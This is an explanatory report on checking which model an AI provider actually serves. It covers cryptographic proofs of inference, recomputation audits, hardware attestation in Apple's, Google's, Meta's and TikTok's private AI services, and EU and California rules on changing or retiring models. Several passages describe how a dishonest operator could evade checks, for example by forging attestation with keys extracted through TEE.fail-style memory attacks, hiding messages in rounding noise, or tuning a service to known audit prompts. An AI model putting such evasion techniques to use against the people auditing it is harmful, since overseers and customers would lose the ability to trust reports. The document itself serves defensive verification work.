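The zkLLM row comes from measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different lengths of text, so the speeds are a better guide to the general trend than to how the systems rank. FlashProve also has an advantage because its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

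Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that proving a 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

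Even checking a proof takes noticeable time and bandwidth. For a Sable proof, the customer has to download 134.8 MiB and then run a check that takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Attestable, a start-up, reports that its own proofs take 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that as of 12 August the company had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not examine its security claims.

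An overhead of 40 to 95 times is too high for ordinary chat but could be acceptable for audits. A provider could sign every answer and prove only the 1% that customers choose afterwards. At Sable's overhead, this would raise the cost of running the model by roughly half.

### What the new proofs cover

The two November systems, Sable and FlashProve, prove different things, according to Solberg's comparison. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule, and the random choices, which depend on a number the client helps set. FlashProve's default proof shows only that a single token was the model's most probable next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but FlashProve does not check sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

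FlashProve hides a model's weights, so a company could use it for a closed model. Each Sable proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. This leak does no harm for an open model, and anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked security proof, but its developers only tested the programs that implement it and did not prove them correct.

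Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too irregular to prove exactly. This changes the answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original in its most probable token at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Solberg found much smaller effects on test scores, which stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test for two other Qwen models. But a provider that adopts such a system has to serve the whole-number version, so it should repeat its safety evaluation on that version.

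A proof also doesn't cover steps outside the proven calculation. If an operator adds a hidden system prompt, the proof has to include a commitment to it, or the customer can't tell what the model received. If a filter blocks a request or a router sends it to another model, a proof of the main model's computation doesn't show whether the operator applied its stated filtering or routing rule.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names two threats that proofs could counter: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user. Proofs suit both cases because the developer can publish the commitment and the customer doesn't have to trust anyone in between. When the developer itself is under suspicion, the commitment should also be recorded in a transparency log with witnesses.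 Otherwise, the developer could show one customer a special model and produce valid proofs for it.

Some researchers trade some certainty for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all intermediate values of a run and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, but a single check can miss a change. The guarantee depends on different models producing visibly different values, and on repeated checks making dishonesty risky. *NanoZK* (2026) instead splits the proof by layer so many machines can work on it at once. A customer who checks only some layers can't rule out a change in the others.

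### Rerunning a sample of requests

If an auditor has the weights, the simplest check is to run the model again. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy and checks at each position whether the copy would have chosen the same next token. Because the answer already exists, the copy can process all its tokens at once, which is usually faster than generating them one by one. Using the provider's text also prevents a small disagreement at one token from changing the text that the copy sees at later positions.

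Small disagreements are common because computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips, software and batch sizes add numbers in different orders, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open models, with random sampling turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' local copies.

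In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and auditor use the same random seed. The auditor can then predict nearly every token, so a dishonest provider can't blame chance for an odd answer, and an honest provider's output should differ mostly where the top choices were nearly tied. The test distinguished 4-bit copies from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (a perfect test scores 1), without adding work for the provider. An 8-bit copy stays closer to the original, so it would probably take more tokens to detect.

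A second version of DiFR compares *activations*, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of them with its answer, and the auditor compares it with a fingerprint from the trusted copy. This version detected 4-bit copies with the same accuracy using only two tokens, and it sends 25% to 75% less data than earlier activation methods.

One of those earlier methods, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), uses *locality-sensitive hashing*. Unlike an ordinary hash, a locality-sensitive hash stays similar when the input changes only a little, so it can tolerate rounding differences. In its tests, *TOPLOC* detected altered models, prompts and numerical precision with no false positives or false negatives, even across different types of graphics chip. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a test that makes no mistakes in 1,000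 trials could still have an error rate of about 0.3%.

Tolerating noise leaves a dishonest provider some room to cheat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a provider could hide messages in supposedly random variation, or use unexplained rounding errors to conceal changes to the software. It argues that the noise is not random, and that an auditor can reproduce an answer bit for bit by matching the provider's hardware setup, software versions, weights, division of work between chips, and batch size. The researchers did this for four types of NVIDIA chip without slowing the service down.

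Cai and colleagues could not match the hosts' answers because they did not know these details. Usually only the batch size changes while a service runs, so a provider could log the other details once and record the batch size with each answer. An auditor with this information could treat any difference from the provider's answer as a fault or a false record. Many companies would hesitate to share it because it shows how they run their systems.

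The auditor should also choose which answers to check, because the provider could offer only those that came from the promised model. The provider should first commit to a record of every request and answer, and the auditor should then pick from it at random. By the arithmetic given earlier, if the provider substitutes 1% of answers, 299 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer. Customers should also keep signed copies of the answers they receive, since the provider could omit some requests from its record or enter false ones.

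For a closed model, the auditor needs access to the weights and probably to customers' private prompts. Gloria Z describes doing the rerun inside a trusted execution environment, so the auditor learns the result without seeing either. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust, though they call this "a tall order" when the parties are rival states.

### Chips that record their own weights

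Some researchers want AI chips, or a device attached to them, to record what is in the chips' memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the work the operator has declared. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart propose this mainly for checking compliance with international agreements, where a government might try to hide a large training run.

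The processor running a deployed model could hash the weights in memory at random times, sign each hash and add it to a public log. An outside verifier could compare the logged hashes with the hash of an approved model. Publishing only hashes would keep the weights secret, and an inspector could demand the original data later if a hash didn't match. Repeated checks would also catch an operator who loaded the approved model at startup and replaced it later.

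The layout of the weights complicates this plan. A large model is split across many chips, and the serving software determines which part goes on each chip and in what format. An operator could change this software and get a new set of hashes for the same model. The log would need a separate list of expected hashes for each layout, or the processor would have to put the weights into a standard order before hashing them.

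Even a correct hash shows only that the model was in the chip's memory. The operator could leave it there unused and answer customers from another machine. Gloria Z suggests random challenges that require a quick calculation with the weights. A chip that had to fetch the weights from elsewhere would respond too late. A timely response proves that the weights are ready to use, but a verifier still has to link them to individual answers and make sure the operator has declared all its chips.

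In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a non-expert, reports that the tools for this kind of verification were still not ready to deploy as of December 2026. This kind of hardware is probably more than a business needs if it only wants to know whether its supplier has changed a model.

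### Choosing between the methods

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the customer has to trust | Chip makers and the people who reviewed the code | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The auditor who holds a copy of the weights |
| Extra computing | About 3% to 15% of throughput in small tests | 41 to 95 times the original run | At most about one extra run for each sampled answer |
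| What the provider has to do | Use suitable hardware and publish hashes | Publish a commitment, serve a whole-number model and compute proofs | Share seeds or fingerprints, and the weights if they are secret |
| System prompt | Covered if the machine measures it | Covered if the proof includes it | Covered if the auditor receives it |
| Filters and routing | Covered if they run on measured machines | Outside the Sable and FlashProve proofs | Covered if the auditor can rerun them too |
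| When the customer finds out | Before sending a prompt | When the proof arrives | After the audit |

Attestation is the most practical choice for checking every request. It adds little overhead, covers software as well as weights, and lets the customer's software refuse a changed service before sending anything. Its main weakness is that it depends on the hardware. Proofs don't, but they currently make most sense for a small number of important answers, or for resellers that customers have good reason to distrust. Recomputation suits open models particularly well, because anyone with enough computing power can do the audit.

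None of these methods works unless the provider takes part. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore treat attestation and behavioural tests as complementary, since outsiders can run the tests without permission. A provider that takes part could also combine attestation with recomputation. If somebody stole a chip maker's signing key and forged attestation reports to hide the use of a cheaper model, rerunning a few hundred tokens could still expose the substitution.

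## AI services that already use attestation, and attacks on the hardware they trust

iPhones, iPads and Macs already check a server's attestation report before they send it certain AI requests. Apple built that system, and Google, Meta and TikTok built similar ones, so that nobody, including their own staff, could read users' private data while a model processed it. None of the four set out to prove which model gives the answer. Still, a server that can run only listed software can't secretly switch to other software, so some of the privacy machinery also protects against silent changes.

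### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's products, runs small models on the device and sends harder work to larger models in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple introduced PCC in 2024, on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request gets there:

1. Apple records the hashes of each software release in a public append-only log.
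2. The server's hardware runs only code that Apple has signed for that particular server. Nobody can add code while it runs, and it has no remote login.
3. The user's device receives a short list of servers that are ready for work. It checks each one's certificate and attestation report, and compares the reported hashes with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. Another company's relay passes it on, which hides the user's internet address.
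5. The server answers and deletes the data.

A device rejects any server whose software is not in the log, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. Apple can enforce this rule because it makes both the devices and the servers, so it could also drop the check in a device update.

Apple logs each release of its server software before using it, but may publish the software later. It promises to publish every production image within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related software updates are out. Researchers could learn on 1 March that the software had changed and have to wait until 30 May to find out how. The delay does little harm to deterrence, but someone whose results changed in March might not be able to inspect the new software until the end of May.

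Hiding users' identities also makes it harder for an operator to give one user a weaker model or an auditor a better one. Apple strips identifying details from the routing information, so its load balancer can't choose a server based on who is asking. The server still reads the prompt, so its software could recognize familiar test questions and treat them differently. The code for doing so would have to be in the images that researchers can inspect, or in something those images load later.

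Outside researchers have tested how well the live service matches Apple's description. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. Apple's published source code checks the signature on a credential sent with each request, but the live servers accepted credentials whose signatures the team had overwritten with zeros. The team concluded that the check exists but seems to be switched off. The immediate risk is small because a request also needs a second, valid token, but reading the source code alone would not have revealed the problem.

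Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, but researchers can still study the software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used Apple's test environment to find a flaw in how the servers start up, and earned a $150,000 award for it.

### Code, weights and prompts

Apple promises to log the hashes of all code that runs on Private Cloud Compute. It protects model files with the same integrity mechanism as code, which makes it hard for an intruder to alter the weights on a server. But this mechanism doesn't create a public record, and Apple doesn't promise in its description to add a labelled log entry whenever the weights change.

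Some settings can also change while a server is running. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks revisions to companies' documents, recorded a July 2026 revision of Apple's PCC Security Guide in its *Change record* (2026). The contents list it recorded includes a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage how servers behave. If weights, filter thresholds or standing instructions reach a server this way, the same logged release could give different answers on different days.

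Part of the deployed configuration is on the user's device. The device decides whether to use a local model or PCC, and Dittmar and colleagues found that it neither shows the user which one it chose nor offers a setting to stay local. It also specifies the model, an adapter (a small set of added weights), and other options. An update to the phone's operating system could therefore change which model is used without adding an entry to the server log.

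Dittmar and colleagues ran benchmarks from December 2025 to early March 2026. Apple announced a new model in January, so they had to check for themselves whether they had tested the same model throughout. They repeated selected requests and got the same results. This check relied on the model's answers rather than on the log, and a small change might not have affected those answers.

They also couldn't explain why the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported on MMLU, a general knowledge test, using the prompt format from Apple's 2024 benchmark. They mainly suspect differences in setup, but say the model may also have been slightly different from the one Apple evaluated. A log entry identifying both the served weights and the evaluated ones would have shown whether the models differed.

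Such a service is also hard to test from outside. PCC has no public API, so the team had to disable security protections on its own Macs to send custom requests. Apple limited each credential to about 1,000 requests a day, and as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could get a credential blocked for a month or two. A 200-answer audit like API-TAIL's would fit within those limits, but it needs a copy of the weights, which Apple keeps secret.

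### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, for demanding work such as complex reasoning and the use of tools. Apple had built the new models with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini family. The servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions to the original design:

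- **A hardware ledger.** Apple keeps an append-only record of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to guard against tampering in the supply chain.
- **Two roots of trust.** A root of trust is the chip or key on which an attestation report ultimately depends. For any component that could leak user data if someone compromised it, the attestation depends on at least two roots from independent vendors.

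Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the software underneath the protected virtual machine. Apple and Google built an open-source version of that software to allow this, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

These arrangements make it hard for the host to change a model alone. To run a different model, a Google employee would need software that Apple had approved or would have to defeat two vendors' hardware. The arrangements do not restrain Apple in the same way, because Apple states that its devices will trust only software it has cryptographically approved, and it requires no other organisation's approval. If Apple releases software that loads a weaker model, both roots of trust will correctly report that the server is running an approved release. Requiring a second organisation's signature on each release would prevent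 Apple from acting alone but would also slow urgent repairs.

Running Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud does not guarantee that a model stays available, since Google can switch off its machines. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Encryption would partly protect users' data from such a demand, but it could not stop Google from obeying an order to shut the service down. Apple still runs its own data centres as well.

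Apple's documentation lagged behind the launch. In June, Apple promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, and update its Security Guide later in the year. It also warned that the service would gain its full protections only gradually, during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ reported that the regions and capacity involved were still undisclosed. That month, the guide's revised table of contents listed new features such as agents and image generation, but no heading mentioned Google Cloud. Apple (2026) published Ernst & Young's audit of how it sets up PCC servers, but the audit covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before the extension began.

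### Google, Meta, TikTok and OpenPcc

Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on chips that Google designs. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review it, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an internal Google service checks the servers' attestation reports and authorises the ones that pass. Google's systems let only authorised servers use a particular key, and the phone trusts a server that can use it. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the reports, whereas an Apple device compares the report with a public log.

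Google publishes hashes of Private AI Compute's application programs before they handle any traffic, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which does not mention hashes of the weights. When Anderson and colleagues reviewed the service, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify whether anyone had tampered with a component. The reviewers couldn't tell whether some programs depended on separate configuration files that the log of hashes did not track, and recommended logging those too. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

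In Google's design, the server that routes each request and the filter that checks each answer both run in protected machines, which would help with detecting changes. If Google logged the server's and filter's settings as well as their programs, the record would cover routing and filtering, which the Sable and FlashProve proofs leave out.

The review concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose users' data. Similar controls on model changes could have stopped the employees whom xAI blamed for two of Grok's 2025 incidents, but they wouldn't stop a change that a company's management had approved.

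Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a memory that lasts between sessions, which Google added in September 2026. Any feature that uses this memory can answer the same prompt differently on different days even if the model has not changed, so an auditor would have to start each test with an empty memory.

Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp. A third party keeps the log of acceptable software hashes, and Meta publishes the software image, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Meta's April 2025 announcement. An outside log operator makes it harder for Meta to hide an entry or show one user a different history. Publishing the image is less useful without reproducible builds. In a security review, Trail of Bits rated their absence a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction in one program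 could add a backdoor. By the end of 2025 Meta had made some progress, but outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce its builds. If Meta loads the weights separately from the image, it could replace the model without a new log entry.

TikTok released the code for its Private Verifiable Compute system in December 2025. In *Private AI*, Sun and Guzzo (2026) describe it as software that others can run in a cloud or on their own premises, with a private chatbot as the example. Other organisations could therefore keep a copy of the service running if TikTok closed its own, provided they had a model to run on it. Sun and Guzzo do not name anyone who runs a public log.

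OpenPcc, the open-source prototype described earlier, is the only one of these systems with published measurements of its performance overhead. *OpenPcc* reports that, in the worst case, the first token took 28.9% longer to arrive for a single short prompt, while the extra delay was below 1% for the longest prompts in the largest batches. The paper also grades its own design and six others on seven properties, and gives its own full marks on all seven. The grades are a rough guide at best. The text criticises Google for running both the service and the hardware that attests to it, yet the table gives Google full marks for keeping the two apart.

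| System | Published code | Reproducible builds | Who runs the log | What the log covers | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | All server images and some source code | No | Apple | All code; no promise to label new weights | Not stated |
| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes of programs | No | Google | Application programs, perhaps not all settings | Not stated |
| Meta Private Processing | Server image | Not fully, as of late 2025 | A third party | Hashes of server images | Not stated |
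| TikTok Private Verifiable Compute | Source code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenPcc | Source code | Yes, by its designers' account | A public log server, separate from the service in the design | Firmware, operating system and programs | Median 6.7% for the first token, 3.8% after that |

A small journaling service comes closer to what a customer worried about model changes would want. It processes entries on rented Microsoft machines for users whose computers are too old to run its model. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the company builds the acceptable measurements into its open-source app, so it can't change what the app accepts without releasing a visible new version. Apple's devices, by contrast, accept any release that Apple logs. The cloud service runs the same model that users with newer computers run locally, so a suspicious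 user could compare the two sets of answers. However, the measurements reveal a swapped model only if they cover the model's weights.

Other companies are opening up their software for privacy reasons. Cohere plans to release all the software that serves models in its Model Vault product, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't store or leak customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). The same auditors could also be asked to check how the software loads the weights.

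### Physical attacks on protected memory

Attestation depends on a chip's ability to keep secrets from its owner. In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a machine can extract such secrets from widely used server processors.

The weak point is the connection between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD encrypt the data that crosses it, but to protect a large memory without slowing the server too much, they use encryption that always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled value. The processor also doesn't reliably detect when someone substitutes an old value for the current one. An attacker with a device on that connection can exploit both weaknesses without breaking the encryption.

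Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published one such attack, Battering RAM, in autumn 2025. Their device cost about $50 and worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. They could read and alter data that Intel's SGX was supposed to protect. On AMD's SEV-SNP they defeated attestation, so a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor could still pass as genuine. The AMD result is more worrying for anyone trying to detect a changed model, because the customer's software would receive a valid report from altered software.

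Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. It worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers, with less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted secret keys from machines protected by Intel's and AMD's newest technology, including keys used to sign attestation reports from a fully updated Intel machine that still counted as trustworthy. They also used forged reports to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's graphics chips, which relies on the processor beside them.

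An operator who extracted such a key from one machine could serve a cheap model from ordinary computers and send every customer a report with the hash of the expensive one. Customers' checks would pass until the chip maker learned of the theft and revoked the key.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA's products are not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks either. The vendors' position is reasonable, because they designed these features mainly for companies that rent computers in guarded data centres and fear a dishonest administrator or another tenant's software. Stronger memory protection exists, but it reduces speed, and in Intel's earlier chips it was practical only for small amounts of memory.

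But advertising for AI services makes broader promises. NVIDIA tells Apple's users that no one, "not even the system's builders", can look at their data. *OpenPcc*, which runs on Intel and NVIDIA hardware of the kind TEE.fail defeated, assumes that the service provider and the cloud company can't obtain the attestation keys even by working together. After TEE.fail, that is too strong a claim about anyone with physical access to the machine.

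### Who has access to the machines

When customers use attestation to check whether a company has changed its model, the possible attacker is the company, not an intruder as most discussions of attestation assume. The company often owns the building and the servers and controls the administrator accounts, so how much an attestation report proves depends on who has physical access to the machine that produced it.

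A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider is the easiest to check. The journal service has no access to Microsoft's data centres, so it would need Microsoft's help to tamper with the hardware. A reseller that rented protected machines from a large cloud company would likewise need that company's help. The cloud company has little to gain from helping a customer pass off one model as another, and a lot to lose.

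A reseller with its own servers is harder to trust, because the savings from substituting a cheaper model could soon cover the cost of the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail. An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip but doesn't prove where it is, so a customer can't tell whether the server is in a guarded data centre or the reseller's back room.

Large companies that make their own chips could defeat attestation on their own servers without a physical attack. Apple issues the certificates for its PCC servers, and Google's internal systems determine which of its servers count as genuine. Either company could vouch for a server that breaks the rules, although several teams would have to cooperate to keep it secret. Google's newest hardware still depends partly on another vendor. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the first confidential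 version of Google's AI chip relies on AMD host processors.

The 2025 attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, not Apple's chips. Apple also planned for attackers with physical access. It photographs the components of each PCC server at high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects tampering, and inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Each user's device also encrypts its requests so that only a few servers can decrypt them, which means one compromised machine can read only a small share of the traffic. This last measure limits how much data an attacker can steal, but is less useful against a company that wants to change the model on all its servers.

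On Google Cloud, Apple controls the software and Google has the machines. Google would need to defeat the hardware's protections to change a model without Apple's cooperation. A stolen Intel key should not be enough where a second vendor also has to vouch for the server, though this second check adds less protection if it relies on Google's own Titan chip. Customers would be safer if both vendors were independent of the company with access to the machines.

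Smaller precautions can limit what a thief gains from a key. Trail of Bits found that Meta's attestation reports originally had no proof that they were recent, so someone who extracted a key from a server could have kept using it later. Meta has since fixed this. A list of approved machines would also help, because a client could reject a report from any chip not on it. Apple's hardware ledger could serve that purpose if it were public and outside inspectors confirmed where each machine was. For now, Apple keeps the ledger itself, and its announcement does not say whether anyone else can read it.

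## Laws and company commitments on changing or retiring a model

Logs and attestation protect customers only if a company adopts them. A law can force a company to disclose information, and a company can also commit itself by publishing a policy. As of December 2026, the European Union and California both have laws that apply when a developer changes a powerful model. Both laws focus on severe risks, and neither requires a company to tell users about every change or to keep a model running.

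### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep the model's technical documentation up to date and show it to regulators on request. The provider must also update the information it gives to companies that build products on the model. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

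These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers in more detail what to do when a model changes. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories to the transparency chapter promise to update their documentation when the facts in it change, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years after release.

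For models with systemic risk, the Code also requires a report to the Commission's AI Office explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company has to update the report if it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that could require an update include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer, so an update may be needed even if the weights stay the same. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

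Whether a changed prompt, filter or router counts therefore depends on its effect on severe risks. Weakening a filter that blocks help with biological weapons would probably count, because the company's case for releasing the model relies on that filter. Making a filter stricter, making the system prompt friendlier or routing easy questions to a cheaper model probably would not. Even when a change counts, the company sends the full report to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

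The Commission's guidelines contain one numerical test, under which a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a threshold of this kind applies mainly to fine-tuning and misses many changes to a deployed service. It doesn't cover rewriting a system prompt, for example, because that uses no training computation.

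### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

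The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change, and only one would have to disclose it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework.

Changing a prompt, filter or router probably doesn't require a new report unless the company's own framework includes such changes. When the law lists modifications to a model, it names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the weights. However, it defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough that someone could argue for including filters.

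Other parts of the law may still apply to a filter. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises a biology filter, removing the filter breaks the law even if nobody considers the model substantially modified. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

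These laws and commitments would have done little about the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025. SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, and only when it causes death or bodily injury. It doesn't cover an employee's edit to a system prompt that pushes a political message and injures nobody.

A separate California law, summarised in the digest at the start of SB 53, applies to substantial modifications of a generative AI "system or service". That wording fits filters and routers better, but the law requires only documentation of the training data, from which a customer would learn nothing about a new filter.

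### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall blame part of the problem on vague terms such as "material change", which leave the decision to the company. They propose replacing them with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability.** The company has to repeat its full safety evaluation if a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or adds a dangerous ability that the model lacked. Regulators might also reconsider who counts as the system's provider.
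- **Drift.** The company has to update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a set threshold. One way to measure this is to convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare the two collections. Another is to count how often answers follow a required format.
- **Component.** The company has to log a disclosure within a fixed period if it changes the system prompt, a filter, retrieval of documents, routing, access to tools, the computing budget for answers, or the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

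If a company adds a stricter biology filter to a model and keeps the model's name, the component trigger applies immediately. The company has to log the filter, however small its effect.

To check for drift, the company sends the same 10,000 ordinary prompts before and after the change. The filter blocks 30 that the service used to answer, or 0.3%. If the threshold is 1%, the company doesn't have to update its documentation. But the filter may have blocked a large share of the few biology questions in the set, so a university biology department could have a much higher share of its prompts blocked.

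The company then sends 500 dangerous biology requests, and the refusal rate rises from 80% to 96%. This change is significant, so the capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation, even though the service has become safer. If the company had to finish the evaluation before deploying the filter, the rule would delay a repair. A sensible version would let the company deploy a stricter filter at once and evaluate afterwards, but require the evaluation before it deployed a weaker one.

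The component trigger is the most useful of the three for customers because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on anyone's judgement of what is material. But its list of components leaves out the weights. Abraham and Bucknall classify quantization as a change to the model rather than to the system around it, so a host that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit weights would have to disclose this only if the change passed a drift or capability threshold. The rank-based test failed to detect 8-bit copies with 100 queries, which suggests that many such changes wouldn't pass one. Adding weights and numerical precision to the list would close this gap with little extra work.

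| Change under the same model name | EU Code: update the risk report | SB 53: publish a new report | Proposed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that adds a dangerous ability | Yes | Probably | Capability |
| 8-bit copy of the same weights | Probably not | Probably not | Only if tests pass a threshold |
| Weaker filter for dangerous biology | Probably | Only if the company's criteria include it | Component, probably capability |
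| Stricter filter | Probably not | Probably not | Component, perhaps capability |
| New tone in the system prompt | Probably not | Probably not | Component, perhaps drift |
| Routing easy questions to a cheaper model | Probably not | Probably not | Component, perhaps drift |

A provider that knew the 10,000 test prompts could tune its service to keep those answers steady while everything else changed. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and suggest changing the test sets regularly or giving qualified outsiders private questions, but they say that neither would remove the problem. Private questions lose some of their value once an auditor uses them, because they pass through the provider's servers and the provider can save them. The component trigger avoids this problem because it uses no test set, but it relies on the company to report its own changes.

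Companies would also object to the cost and to losing the freedom to adjust a service quietly. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. They claim only that such rules can work in industries whose technology keeps changing, not that AI carries the same risks. The comparison is less convincing when changes are frequent, because an AI company may well edit its prompts several times a week, far more often than an aircraft maker usually modifies its planes. For such edits, a short log entry is a more realistic requirement than a review.

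Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce if providers can forbid outsiders to test their services, and several providers' terms may do so. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a *safe harbour*, legal protection for people who benchmark a service in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

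Testers should have to notify the provider only after they finish, because a provider that knew about the test could treat their account differently. A rule against commercial purposes could also exclude paid auditors, who face more risk from the terms of service than university researchers do.

### How much notice companies give before retiring a model

No duty described above requires a company to warn customers before it retires a model, so customers depend on the company's own policy. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also gives a "tentative" date for each active model, usually a year after release, before which Anthropic does not expect to retire it. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, that date is 9 June 2027. Requests to a retired model fail.

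The page also lists past retirements, so anyone can check them against the promise. All eleven announcements since September 2024 gave at least 60 days' notice. Customers got about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but the five announcements in 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days. The dates don't apply to Amazon's Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Google's cloud service, where Amazon and Google set their own.

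OpenAI promises more notice in its API: at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image models, and perhaps only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Software can read a model's shutdown date through the API, and some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that date.

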